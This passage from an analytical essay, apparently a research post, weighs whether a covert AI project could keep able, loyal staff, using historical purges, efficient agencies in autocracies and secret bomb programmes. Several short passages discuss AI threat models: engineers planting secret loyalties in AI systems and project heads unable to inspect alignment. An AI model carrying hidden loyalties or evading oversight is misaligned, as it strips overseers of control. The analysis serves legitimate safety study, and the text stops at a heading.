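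Zakharov and Sonin also tried to work out whether Stalin was responding to a plot. They modelled the generals as a network of acquaintances. In their model, a ruler who knows one plotter's name should arrest the people around him, while a ruler who has no names should spread the arrests evenly, so that no group large enough for a coup stays connected. In June 1937 the authorities shot Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky as the supposed leader of a conspiracy. Generals who had served under him or his co-defendants were at slightly higher risk of arrest that spring, but not over the purge as a whole, so the arrests looked like those of a ruler who had no plotters' names.

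A ruler who purges in this way removes people for what they might one day be able to do, even if they have done nothing wrong. Zakharov and Sonin cite Bai and Zhou (2019) for evidence that competence can count against civilian officials too. If the head of a covert project reasoned as Stalin seems to have, capable staff would be at risk even if they had never raised an objection.

### Did the army fight worse?

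Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and within a year the Red Army had lost huge numbers of men and much territory. Historians have often blamed the purge. Zakharov and Sonin add some evidence from promotions. In May 1939, the younger generals who had escaped arrest were less likely than the older ones to hold an important command, but in 1941–42 the younger officers won promotion more often. If youth is a sign of ability, the army in wartime needed the kind of officer Stalin had removed.

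This evidence is only correlational. Promotion records don't measure performance in battle, and wars may favour young commanders because command is exhausting. A stronger test would compare how well units fought after losing many of their officers to the purge with how well units fought after losing few.

An article on HistoryNet argues that defenders of the army exaggerated the damage, partly to shift the blame for 1941 onto Stalin. Historians once thought the army might have lost 50,000 of its roughly 100,000 officers to the purge. The archives now show that it lost far fewer than half, and it added almost 14,000 new officers in 1937. Zakharov and Sonin cite a figure of 24,000 officers whom the army discharged in 1937–38 and never took back.

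The two accounts are easier to reconcile when rank is considered. In the Soviet Pacific Fleet, the authorities arrested 29 of the 34 most senior officers, but only 99 of 879 captain-lieutenants, who were several ranks lower. An army can replace junior officers quickly, but training a corps commander takes more than a year. A purge that removes few people can therefore still do serious damage if those people are the hardest to replace. The same would apply to an AI project that lost five of its two hundred people, if those five were the ones who understood how to test the model.

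Broader research looks at coup-proofing, which means organising an army so that it can't easily overthrow the government. Mattingly summarises two of the main works. Talmadge argues in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that coup-proofing undermines performance in battle. Brooks (2006) examined the Egyptian army in the wars of 1967 and 1973 and found that it became more effective as political conflict at home declined. Comparing one country with itself is useful because its population and wealth change little in six years. But Egypt also had those six years to learn from its defeat, so the decline in political conflict may not explain all of the improvement.

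Some rulers use fear to make up for a lack of loyalty. *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War* (Lyall and Zhukov 2023) studies armies that turned their weapons on their own soldiers to force them to fight, as the Red Army did. It argues that the practice reduces desertion and early surrender but increases deaths and injuries, because reluctant soldiers stay on the battlefield. An outsider who looked only at desertion would therefore think the army had improved.

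### Why loyal officials sometimes do less

Fascist Italy provides a rare chance to compare loyalists and career officials in the same job. Each province had a prefect, the government's chief representative there, who directed the surveillance of political opponents. *Feather-handed Fascists* (Grau-Vilalta, Vicari and Xamo, 2026) matches the biographies of all 415 prefects who served between 1922 and 1940 with nearly 100,000 police dossiers on individual opponents. It measures loyalty by when a prefect joined the Fascist Party. Someone who joined before October 1922, when the party came to power, had little to gain and was probably a believer. Later members may have joined to advance their careers, and from 1932 new prefects had to be members.

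The researchers compared the same province under different prefects, adjusting for nationwide changes in each year. A province averaged about 31 new dossiers a year. It opened 5.6 fewer (18%) under a prefect who had joined the party voluntarily, and 6.8 fewer (22%) under one who had joined before October 1922. Grau-Vilalta and colleagues had put the drop at about 15% in a 2025 presentation of the same research.

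The gap stayed much the same when the researchers took account of prefects' degrees and years of experience, which suggests that it did not arise because the loyalists were less competent. The researchers' preferred explanation is that career officials, unlike early Fascists, still had to prove their loyalty and could do so only by working harder at the regime's most sensitive task.

Two further findings support this explanation. Early Fascists needed fewer dossiers than their colleagues for the same job security. The career officials' extra dossiers were mostly about working-class people, the regime's most obvious suspects. In the 2025 analysis, people in low-skilled jobs accounted for nearly all of the difference between the two groups. The analysis also found limited support for another explanation, that opponents went underground when a prefect with a violent reputation arrived.

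Qian and Bai (2024), whose work Grau-Vilalta and colleagues discuss, found something similar in Mao's China. Mao had less trust in officials who had spent the civil war undercover in enemy territory, and they carried out broader purges than the veterans who had fought beside him.

More dossiers don't necessarily mean better police work. If a prefect opened a file on every factory worker who complained, the total would rise without the police finding a single plot. The number of dossiers measures effort at most, so it can't show whether loyalists were worse at the job. But it shows that people whom a ruler distrusts may work hardest for him. Long hours and impressive output at a secretive AI laboratory would therefore be poor evidence that its staff believed in its work.

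### China's purge since 2022

Xi has been removing so many senior officers that researchers can test both questions on a current case. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington (CSIS, 2026) keeps a database of the purge that runs to 20 February 2026. It covers only generals, lieutenant generals and their naval equivalents, because there is too little public information about lower ranks. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) counts 101 such officers since 2022. Of these, 36 had been officially purged, and 65 had gone missing or might have been purged, judging by their absence from important meetings. Some of the 65 may yet return, as at least one general who had disappeared did.

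Of the 47 officers who held the top rank in 2022 or reached it later, 41 were on the list. Xi promoted 35 officers to the top rank from 2020 onwards, and by February 2026 he had purged or apparently purged 29 of them. Zhang Youxia, the most senior general to fall, came from a family with long ties to Xi's. Several of these men would count as loyalists under Mattingly's method. Either such ties were a poor guide to loyalty or Xi no longer thought them enough.

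So far, the purges have not disrupted routine operations. Lin and colleagues found that Chinese military activity increased in 2025 around Taiwan, near Japan and in the South China Sea. In CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, Suyash Desai reports that the number of exercises along the Indian border stayed roughly constant even though six senior officials there were purged in 2024 and 2025.

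Complicated operations seem to have suffered more. In 2024 the PLA began large exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of the event that provoked them. In 2025 the delay was 19 days in April and 12 days in December. The April operation was also simpler, and the regional command didn't announce its name until the second day. Joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 in 2024, four of which combined several branches of the armed forces, to six in 2025, none of which did. Beijing may have delayed the Taiwan exercises for political reasons, as Lin acknowledges, and the number of exercises with Russia varies from year to year.

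Even if the purge caused these problems, they may come from vacancies rather than poor replacements. The command responsible for Taiwan had no commander between March and December 2025. Xi appointed one on 22 December, and seven days later the command held a larger and well-planned exercise. In February 2026, only 11 of 52 key posts in the armed forces had a permanent holder, while acting officers filled 23. Most of the evidence so far is about the effects of vacancies, and it will take longer to learn whether the replacements are competent.

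On the pessimistic reading, Xi has removed officers whose experience the PLA can't quickly replace. Wuthnow (2026) notes in *The Danger in the Middle* that 29 of 43 generals and admirals on an official American list of purged officers were senior operational commanders. Taylor Fravel calculates in the CSIS collection that the purge has affected about half of the PLA's 176 leadership posts. The purge has also cut the pool of officers next in line for the top commands by more than a third, and an officer normally has to spend three to five years in a grade before promotion.

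Some of the purged officers may have been bad at their jobs, which supports an optimistic reading of the purges. Investigators have been looking into corrupt purchasing in the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles, and all four of its past commanders have been purged. An officer who takes bribes for faulty equipment weakens the army regardless of his combat experience. Wuthnow expects the next generation to be better educated and more used to operations that combine several services. Yang Zhibin, the new commander of the forces opposite Taiwan, had been deputy commander in three regions.

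Both readings may be right about different kinds of competence. Wuthnow thinks the new generals will have better qualifications but less power to resist if Xi wants a risky war. In the CSIS collection, Thomas Christensen argues that if the old generals fell because they doubted that the army could meet Xi's goal of being ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, their successors will have a strong incentive to pass on only good news. Xi could then have a more skilled army and a less accurate idea of what it can do. For a covert AI project, that combination would be worse than a general shortage of talent, because skilled engineers would keep making the system more powerful while the project's leaders heard less about the risks.

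### Rulers who keep both qualities

Mattingly cites Reiter (2020), who argues that some leaders coup-proof their armies without lowering the quality of the officers. China's political commissars may be an example. They serve beside military commanders and monitor their political loyalty, which in principle lets the party appoint commanders for their talent. The recent purge suggests that Xi didn't find this monitoring sufficient, although he removed commissars too.

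Civilian promotions in China also fit poorly with a strict tradeoff. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015) found that good results improve a provincial leader's chances of promotion more if he also has connections at the top. A ruler who simply preferred loyal but mediocre officials would not reward results among the people closest to him.

Rulers can also move officials around instead of dismissing them. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) examined autocratic cabinets between 1967 and 2020. In a typical year, a ruler dismissed about one in seven top officials and moved another one in seven to a different post. Dismissals were associated with a higher risk of the ruler losing power, and reshuffles with a lower risk. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had eight heads of the security police between 1994 and 2020. Only one retired, while the others became ambassadors, heads of state companies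 or senior security officials. Officials who are moved around can't easily build a following in one place, but they can expect to keep a good job if they stay loyal.

The study measures how long rulers last, not how well they govern. Rulers who already felt safe may also have had less reason to dismiss people. Baturo and Olar tried to account for this, but they accept that they can't prove cause and effect. Reshuffling gives officials less time to master any one job, but it keeps able people whom a purge would have removed.

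Cabinet records from 45 autocracies between 1966 and 2020 show no sign that rulers systematically replaced well-educated ministers with less educated ones the longer they stayed in office. The share of ministers with political experience did fall on average. This pattern fits Egorov and Sonin's narrower idea of competence, but it is less reassuring for an AI project, where the two kinds of competence can be nearly the same.

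### The people no purge list contains

All of this evidence concerns people who had already joined. Mattingly's 674 officers had reached at least deputy regional commander, and every officer in the Red Army study was a general. They had come through decades of selection, and the data leave out anyone who refused to serve, left early or failed to win a first promotion.

Studies of promotions can miss the talent an organisation loses before it hires anyone. Suppose that 100 able people and 100 mediocre ones could work for an organisation, but 80 of the able people and 20 of the mediocre ones dislike its purpose and stay away. The organisation now has 20 able staff and 80 mediocre ones. If its head promotes strictly on merit, a study of promotions will find no preference for mediocrity, although the organisation has lost four-fifths of the able people it might have had. Such a study can also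 overstate the harm from favouritism, because a ruler with a pool full of excellent people can promote friends and still have competent officials. Records of military purges have a similar limitation. Scharpf and Gläßel (2020) found that in Argentina under military rule the least capable officers joined the secret police, a pattern that a list of purged officers would not reveal.

The people in these studies also had fewer ways to leave than an AI researcher has. A Soviet general could not resign and join a competing army, and Stalin could have him shot. The head of a covert project in a democracy can dismiss people but can't imprison them, and many who object to the work will never apply. Identifying them would require finding records of people who turned down jobs or asking potential recruits what work they would refuse.

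## Where autocrats keep able people

Some dictatorships run public bodies that work very well. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, owns Aramco, the world's largest oil company. Hertog (2008) notes in *Petromin* that most people in the industry consider Aramco well managed. Political scientists call such a body a pocket of effectiveness, a public organisation that does its official job fairly well in a state where most do not. If a ruler can protect able people when he needs them, the head of a covert project might be able to do the same.

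The idea comes from studies of industrialising countries. In *Politician's Dilemma* (1994), Barbara Geddes argued that politicians want competent officials to help the economy but also need government jobs to reward their supporters. Some Brazilian presidents dealt with this by keeping patronage out of a few agencies and handing out jobs in the rest. Peter Evans added in *Embedded Autonomy* (1995) that an effective agency needs close enough ties to business to learn what firms need, and enough independence to refuse them. *The politics of state capacity and development in Africa* (Hickey 2019) connects this older work with newer research on African states.

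### How researchers find them

Mohan's *Pockets of effectiveness* (2019) explains that researchers judge an agency against its own mandate or against other agencies in the same state. Neither standard shows that the agency does any good. Hickey gives the example of Angola's oil officials, who were effective at their immediate job but were part of a wider scheme to enrich the elite.

Most studies have also started with successful agencies and looked for what they had in common, which can be misleading. Suppose that 80 of a country's 100 agencies have a powerful patron, and that ten agencies work well, eight of which have a patron. A researcher who studies only those ten will find that 80% have patrons and may conclude that patrons explain their success. But 8 of the 80 agencies with a patron work well, as do 2 of the 20 without one, so the success rate is 10% in both groups. Leonard's *Where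 Are 'Pockets' of Effective Agencies Likely in Weak Governance States* (2008) found that case studies dominated the field and had produced a very large number of hypotheses, which Leonard condensed into five groups.

Hickey's project first chose Ghana, Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia because power is distributed differently in each, and later added Kenya. It then surveyed experts on which public bodies performed well, and they mainly named finance ministries, central banks and tax authorities. This is better than starting from famous successes, but the team still studied high performers in depth, so it learned less about similar agencies that failed.

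### Why a ruler would protect one

Rulers protect the agencies and industries they need. In Ghana, successive governments from different parties have shielded the Cocoa Board because cocoa is one of the state's main sources of foreign currency. Rulers may also have a private interest in an industry. Uganda's president and many of its ministers own cattle, and Hickey cites research finding that the dairy industry has received more attention than fisheries, although fisheries contributed 7–8% of national income.

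Experts are also safer to keep if their work gives them no means of using force. A central banker who turns against the president can raise interest rates but commands no troops. This isn't a strict rule, since Mattingly found that China's leaders also promoted combat veterans. Pockets of effectiveness also seem more common where a small group of highly trained people can do the job than in mass services such as schools.

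Some experts have no political base of their own. In Saudi Arabia, princes hold power and recruit commoners to run ministries and companies. A commoner could manage the country's oil for decades, but he had no prospect of becoming king and owed his position to the prince who had chosen him.

Separate recruitment and pay keep out people who want a job as a reward. From 1937, Getúlio Vargas, Brazil's authoritarian president, set up agencies that answered directly to him and got their money from outside the regular budget. He appointed heads with technical expertise and encouraged them to hire people like themselves. Pay is only part of the attraction. Hickey cites work by Merilee Grindle in which a sense of mission mattered more for performance than rules or salaries.

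The sociologist Erin Metz McDonnell studies how such groups work internally. In an abstract that Opalo quotes in *Patchwork Leviathans?*, she describes them as "interstitial", meaning that they sit within a larger organisation whose usual practices conflict with theirs. They also differ from well-run offices in the West. Her 2017 article, which the Kellogg Institute summarises, compares organisations within the Ghanaian state and adds brief cases from the nineteenth-century United States, early twentieth-century China, Kenya and Nigeria. Her book *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020) develops the argument. The range of cases suggests that pockets of effectiveness also occur outside dictatorships.

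The last mechanism is personal protection. According to Hertog's *Fiefdoms and Bureaucrats*, a Saudi minister used his own discretion to help set up what became one of the best central banks in the Middle East. Protection has to be maintained, and the heads of these bodies are often good politicians. Before Uganda's 2016 election, the governor of the central bank used the international press to help defend the bank's independence.

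Autocrats seem more likely to keep able people when their own position is secure. Hickey cites Michael Roll's finding that pockets of effectiveness are more likely under strong leaders who face little risk. That fits Egorov and Sonin's model, in which a dictator in less danger chooses a more competent vizier.

### Two oil companies in one kingdom

*Defying the resource curse* (Hertog, 2010) gives two reasons why several Gulf monarchies own profitable, well-managed companies when most oil states do not. These monarchies had no history of populist mass politics, and their rulers could set economic policy without much pressure from others. By contrast, the military rulers of Egypt, Syria and Libya used state companies to provide jobs and cheap goods in return for obedience (*Can there be good Middle Eastern state-owned enterprises?*, Good Authority, 2015).

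These conditions can't be enough, because they didn't make Saudi Arabia's Petromin a success. The government founded Petromin in 1962 as a future national oil company, while American firms owned Aramco. King Faisal's trusted oil minister, Ahmad Zaki Yamani, protected Petromin, and its clever governor, Abdulhadi Taher, had worked on a doctorate at Berkeley. Yet many of its ventures failed. Despite enormous spending, its output of refined products rose only from 226,000 to 349,000 barrels a day between 1970 and 1984.

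Many of Petromin's employees seemed underqualified. Hertog reports speculation that Taher would not tolerate subordinates who were too smart. If so, Yamani's protection let Taher favor less able subordinates, as dictators do in the models, but one level further down the hierarchy.

Aramco trained Saudi managers and sent some of them to American universities. The Saudi state bought the company in stages between 1972 and 1980 but left its structure alone. Ali Naimi, who had worked there since he was 11, became its president in 1983.

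Aramco and Petromin operated under the same kings and the same oil minister, so a powerful patron and a ruler's need for oil money can't explain why Aramco did so much better. The way they recruited and trained people is a more promising explanation. But Aramco also had an easier task, since it was already an established business while Petromin was trying to build several industries from almost nothing.

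### Russia's central bank

Elvira Nabiullina has run the Bank of Russia since June 2013. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about half of the bank's foreign reserves. Within days, the bank more than doubled its main interest rate to 20% and restricted transfers abroad. The rouble collapsed and then recovered within months. Nabiullina won a third term in April 2022, according to Vechernyaya Kazan's *Nabiullina Answers a Question About a New Term* (2026).

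War spending then drove up prices, and by late 2024 the bank had raised the rate to 21%. It then made a long series of cuts to 14% and held the rate there in September 2026, its first pause in a year and a half, according to Meduza's *Russia's central bank holds key rate at 14% for the first time* (2026). It held the rate again on 23 October. Inflation stood at 6.8%, and Xinhua's *Russian central bank keeps key rate unchanged at 14 pct* (2026) reported that the bank expected 7.1–7.6% by the end of the year. Six weeks earlier it had forecast 6–7%. It still expected to reach its 4% target in 2027.

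The October decision was unwelcome to borrowers. The Moscow Times' *Russian Central Bank Holds Key Interest Rate Steady* (2026) contrasted the risk of inflation with the need for cheaper credit while the Kremlin was prioritizing war spending. Nabiullina's statement after the meeting (2026) explained the reasons fairly frankly. The government's three-year budget was slightly more cautious than the bank had assumed in July, which on its own would have allowed further cuts. But a temporary loss of production capacity might push up prices for longer than expected, so the bank raised its forecast for interest rates.

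The mechanisms fit this case well. Vladimir Putin needs a working currency to pay for the war, and Nabiullina has neither troops nor a party. She can tell the public that interest rates must stay high. Her skill makes the war easier to afford, but it doesn't improve the judgement of the people who decided to fight it. The Bank of Russia can therefore be a pocket of effectiveness while Putin gets poor information about his army, as Sonin suspected.

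The arrangement also depends heavily on one person. Nabiullina's term ends in June 2027, and the law does not allow her a fourth term. In December 2026 Andrei Kostin, head of the state bank VTB, proposed that she run the central bank for life. The chairman of the parliamentary committee on financial markets suggested considering a change in the law, and BFM.ru's *Siluanov Joins the Initiative to Extend Nabiullina's Term* (2026) reported that the finance minister had joined the calls to keep her. Mamrov's *Peskov Recalls the Fixed Length of Nabiullina's Term* (2026) reported that the Kremlin's spokesman declined to comment on the proposals but added that decision-makers always take account of the views of business. Some of this may be flattery, but the proposals also suggest that powerful people doubt the next governor would be as good or as well protected.

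### Franco's economists

After the Spanish Civil War, Francisco Franco tried to make Spain self-sufficient and kept tight control over trade. By the late 1950s the country was running out of foreign currency. In February 1957 he appointed Mariano Navarro Rubio as finance minister and Alberto Ullastres as commerce minister. Both belonged to Opus Dei, a Catholic organisation with many members in the professions.

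Their Stabilisation Plan of July 1959 devalued the peseta, cut public spending, restricted credit and opened the economy to more foreign trade and investment. The International Monetary Fund and other lenders supported it. Franco had little enthusiasm for the plan, but the alternative was bankruptcy. After a short recession, Spain grew faster in the 1960s than almost any other country in Europe.

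Egorov and Sonin link the appointments to an earlier fall in repression. The currency crisis explains them just as well, and a single case can't show which mattered more.

The reformers had few means of threatening Franco. They changed economic policy but left the army, the police and his own powers alone. They had allies, including Luis Carrero Blanco, Franco's closest aide. Laureano López Rodó, an Opus Dei lawyer, oversaw administrative reform under him. Rivals in the Falange, Spain's fascist party, saw the Opus Dei ministers as a competing faction. But the reformers lacked a mass following and depended on Franco and Carrero Blanco for their posts.

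### Experts without allies

Liu (2024), in *Loyalty-Competence Tradeoff 2.0*, argues that rulers can escape the tradeoff by appointing "weak experts", who have strong professional skills but few political connections. The argument builds on Victor Shih's *Coalition of the Weak* (2022), which describes how Mao Zedong replaced experienced comrades with political novices who had no other strongman to turn to. Unlike Liu's weak experts, these novices lacked professional skills as well as connections.

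Liu tested the idea on the governors and party secretaries of China's provinces from 2013 to 2022. Liu counted officials as experts if they had studied science or engineering and worked in a related field, and as weak if they first reached provincial or ministerial rank under Xi Jinping. Provinces led by weak experts registered more high-tech patents two years later and got more patents for each unit of government funding. Their annual reports also contained more phrases signalling loyalty to Xi and more closely resembled the central government's report from the year before.

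The results on competence are modest. In the simplest comparison, weak experts have an advantage of 0.97 on Liu's logarithmic scale for patents. Adjusting for each province's high-tech firms, workers and funding reduces this to 0.11, so most of the original gap seems to reflect where these officials worked.

The measure of weakness is a bigger problem. Liu classes experts as weak if they were first promoted under Xi, but uses the same test to identify members of Xi's own faction. A "weak" expert may therefore have Xi as an ally. Liu also reports that by 2022 weak experts outnumbered other provincial leaders, but the number of officials first promoted under Xi was bound to grow the longer he stayed in power. Praise in an official report also takes little effort, and an official who feels insecure has good reason to offer plenty of it.

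The idea can still be right even if this test of it is weak, and Zakharov's model offers one way to check it. With a post again worth 10, an able minister with many allies would lose 2 on average if the dictator fell, and a mediocre one would lose 8. An able minister without allies might have a 40% chance of an equally good post, because the next ruler would value the minister's skill but nobody would recommend them. That minister would lose 6 on average, three times as much as the well-connected one but still less than the mediocre one.

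A lack of allies also makes it hard to organise a coup, which needs many people, but it does much less to stop an expert from leaving. Hickey notes that staff in most pockets of effectiveness are highly paid and well connected to opportunities around the world, so a person who is politically weak at home may be in demand abroad. Foreign governments can reduce that demand. The United States sanctioned Nabiullina in September 2022, which made a career in the West less likely and probably left her more dependent on Putin.

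Experts with little political power are much safer for a dictator than for the head of a covert AI project, because a single engineer acting alone could expose the project.

### How enclaves end

Sometimes the ruler starts making exceptions, and each one makes the next harder to refuse. In 1984 the Saudi government had Petromin sell 34 million barrels of oil to pay for ten Boeing 747s. Princes acted as middlemen in other sales. One of Petromin's refineries was a pet project of King Fahd, whom the Greek partner had courted by designing large yachts for him. The refinery did not start production until 1990. Petromin was never especially efficient, but the same kind of favour could ruin a better company.

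Other enclaves lose their patron. A nephew assassinated King Faisal in March 1975, and by October the new crown prince, Fahd, had moved petrochemicals and mining from Petromin to a ministry run by one of his protégés. Yamani kept his post until 1986, when he learned from television that he had been dismissed. In Spain, Basque separatists killed Carrero Blanco in December 1973, and the government formed the following month left out López Rodó. A change of regime can have the same effect. Several observers of Brazil say the agencies Vargas had protected suffered when civilian rule and party competition returned.

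Aramco survived Faisal's death and Yamani's fall. Hertog thinks its managers would probably have caused a political crisis if the government had forced a merger with Petromin. By then these experts were no longer weak, because they could defend the company together and the state depended on its oil. They used that power to protect how the company worked and did not challenge the royal family.

A purge is the most violent way for an able person's service to end. Soviet leaders hired engineers and other specialists to industrialise the country, and in 1930 put some of them on trial as members of a supposed "Industrial Party". Liu cites Kendall Bailes's argument that the aim was to suppress specialists whose influence and independence were growing. Liu also cites Bai and Zhou, who found that Mao selected competent people when he needed them, as in civil war or economic crisis, and dismissed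 many of them once conditions had improved. Experts who solve a ruler's problem may therefore be less safe afterwards, because the ruler no longer needs them.

### Could a covert AI project be an enclave?

In some ways a covert AI project would make a natural enclave. Its head would badly need the output and might be able to offer very high pay, recruit through private contacts and protect the staff from interference. If the task is narrow enough, a pocket of effectiveness needs at most a few hundred good people, and the rest of the organisation can be mediocre. The project could therefore have enough skilled engineers even if avoiding objectors shrinks and skews the pool of talent, which is the second link of the argument.

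People who control a powerful AI system might be able to use it against the head of the project, whereas economists who keep a currency stable can't use that work to remove the ruler. *AI-enabled coups* warns of AI systems with secret loyalties, and an engineer could in principle make a system loyal to the engineer. The head would need an able inspector to detect this and would then have to trust the inspector. A ruler can keep an enclave of able people even for dangerous work, as Stalin did by protecting physicists in the Soviet atomic project, but a physicist who designed a bomb did not control its use.

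A ruler can also see much of what a successful enclave produces. A king can count barrels of oil, and a president can follow prices and the exchange rate. The head of an AI project can see whether a system is becoming more capable, but will find it much harder to see whether it is aligned. A head who protects people according to visible results will tend to favour engineers who make the system more powerful over researchers who find faults in it. No study of pockets of effectiveness tests this directly, but if it is true, a project could be excellent at building AI and still be poor at controlling it.

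Secrecy would also take away some of the defences that enclaves use. Uganda's central bank governor could speak to foreign newspapers, and Aramco's managers could lobby within the Saudi elite. Safety researchers in a covert project could not appeal to outsiders without exposing it, so they would depend entirely on the head's willingness to listen.

The position of researchers on a covert AI project could weaken just as their work became more important. A dictator who dismisses his economists still needs someone to run the economy, but if an AI system learned to do AI research, the head of the project might no longer need most of the people who built the system, including those best able to tell whether it was safe to rely on.

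## What secret weapons programmes show

Secret weapons programmes are the closest historical parallel to a covert AI project. They need rare technical skill and must hide its purpose from most people. Two of the largest succeeded. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, and the Soviet project tested a bomb in 1949. Their success suggests that secrecy and loyalty screening don't always drive away the best people. Other programmes failed, at least in part. Iraq under Saddam Hussein and Libya under Muammar Gaddafi never built an atomic bomb. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, made chemical weapons but failed with biological ones.

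| Programme | Staff | Who did the technical work | What they knew | Could they argue with leaders? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 125,000 at the peak | Leading scientists, including some security risks | Top scientists knew the aim, most workers did not | Freely about physics, with little effect about policy | Bomb in 1945 |
| Soviet project | Perhaps 600,000 in all | Leading physicists, including a former prisoner | Leading physicists knew the aim | About physics, at some risk | Bomb in 1949 |
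| Iraq | Short of skilled staff | The country's few nuclear scientists | Aim known at the top, tasks often unclear | Nobody wanted to give Saddam bad news | No bomb by 1991 |
| Libya | Very short of scientists | Whoever was available, including foreigners | Tasks often unclear | Scientists told Gaddafi only part of the story | Abandoned in 2003 |
| Aum Shinrikyo | A small group | Members of the sect | The inner group knew the aim | Little sign of it | Chemical attacks, no working biological weapon |

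### Security risks worth keeping

According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, the project's leaders were short of trained people, so they weighed the risk posed by each scientist with a doubtful record against what that scientist could contribute. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, put finishing the bomb quickly above everything else.

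In February 1943 Groves chose the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. Oppenheimer had only an interim security clearance. He had given money to Communist-backed causes, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Communists. That June a counterintelligence officer, Boris Pash, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party. Even so, Pash suggested a stern warning and two bodyguards who would also watch him, rather than dismissal. He expected Oppenheimer to cooperate to protect his reputation and win the honour that success would bring. In July Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared "without delay". The government revoked the clearance in 1954, nine years after the first successful test of the bomb.

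The Manhattan Project dismissed some staff at its Berkeley and Chicago laboratories for passing information to Soviet agents. But it missed the physicist Klaus Fuchs and the army sergeant David Greenglass, who were spying at Los Alamos, and learned of the espionage there only after the war.

The United States therefore lost some secrets by keeping people of doubtful loyalty, but it still built the bomb. Keeping them would be much harder to justify in a project that a single leak could end.

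Stalin purged many of his generals but kept physicists he had reason to distrust. Lev Landau, one of the country's best theoretical physicists, was arrested in 1938 for anti-Soviet activity and spent a year in prison. He later did calculations for the atomic bomb. Pyotr Kapitsa complained to Stalin in 1945 about Lavrenty Beria, the security chief who oversaw the bomb project. Kapitsa left the project and lost his institute, but survived.

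*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) gives the size of the Soviet atomic bomb project in 1943 as only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The project eventually grew to about the same size as the American one, if the estimate of 600,000 people cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein 2013) is right. It is weaker evidence than the Manhattan Project that a secret programme can do original work, because Soviet scientists were guided by stolen American information. They also had little freedom to refuse the work.

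### Half a million people who didn't know the aim

Compartmentalisation means giving people only the information they need for their own jobs. Under the Manhattan Project's rules, employees worked in small teams where possible and could not inspect or discuss what other teams were doing. Officials split up blueprints so that nobody could learn much about the whole from any one of them. At one plant they gave workers a plausible but false account of what they were making.

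Wellerstein used personnel records to work out how many people the Manhattan Project employed. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, and about half a million people, or roughly one American in 250, worked on the bomb during the war. At most a couple of thousand were at Los Alamos. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, many of the others learned what they had been working on when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

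This weakens the first step of the argument about covert AI projects, because a project that can hide its aim from likely objectors doesn't need to avoid hiring them. It also doesn't matter much if they leave, because they have little to tell anyone. About a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford, the Manhattan Project's site in Washington state, left every month, but those who didn't know about the bomb could not resign over it. Of the workers who resigned, 26% gave illness as the reason, 13% cited poor working conditions and 2% complained about pay.

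Compartmentalisation also made the work harder. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, saying it meant doing an extremely difficult job with "three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American programme, told Congress after the war that it had delayed a crucial discovery by 18 months. But Groves thought it made people more efficient by keeping them to their own tasks.

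Nobody can check Szilard's figure, and he had long been at odds with the army. The physicist James Franck is a more persuasive witness because he thought the secrecy had wasted talent and time even though he accepted that it had been necessary.

Groves made an exception for the people who had to solve the hardest problems. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly scientific meetings at Los Alamos, where senior scientists could discuss one another's work, although the Nuclear Museum stresses that this openness stayed "inside the fence". The very large workforce outside this small, well-informed group knew almost nothing about the project.

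Keeping workers ignorant could also be dangerous. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee were storing nuclear material unsafely because nobody had told them what it could do. The army didn't want to tell them, but it agreed after Oppenheimer sent Feynman to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood the danger.

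A covert AI project could likewise hide its purpose from electricians or data labellers, but hiding it from safety researchers would be much harder. Compartmentalisation therefore eases the talent problem for most jobs, but helps least with the jobs on which safety depends.

### Objecting without leaving

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had given up its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who then left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

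Rotblat later wrote in *Rotblat Account* that the most common reason others had stayed was scientific curiosity. Many wanted to see whether their calculations were right before they joined any debate about using the bomb. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others were afraid of harming their careers. Rotblat believed most scientists had no moral worries and were content to let other people decide.

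These are one man's impressions, and he had little chance to test them at the time. When he asked to leave, security officers accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb, and produced a thick file as evidence. He showed that the evidence was false, but the officers still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his colleagues never learned that someone had resigned on principle, which may have made others less likely to follow. The same screening had failed to detect Fuchs, a real spy who was still at Los Alamos.

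Other scientists objected but kept working. In June 1945 the Franck Report, written by a committee that Franck chaired at the Chicago laboratory, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it against Japan. A panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July about 70 people at Chicago signed a petition by Szilard asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Truman did not see the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

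In *Linkpost*, Langosco (2022) reviews Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis's study of these failures. The study's strongest claim is that scientists can't reliably influence such decisions unless they make the decisions themselves. Langosco is not fully convinced, but accepts that scientists need to understand the institutions they are trying to influence.

The petitioners had serious moral objections, but they did not resign or tell the newspapers. They had joined to help win a war they supported, and they could at least put their case to officials. Researchers who discovered that an AI project had an illegitimate aim might not have either of these reasons to stay quiet.

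### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

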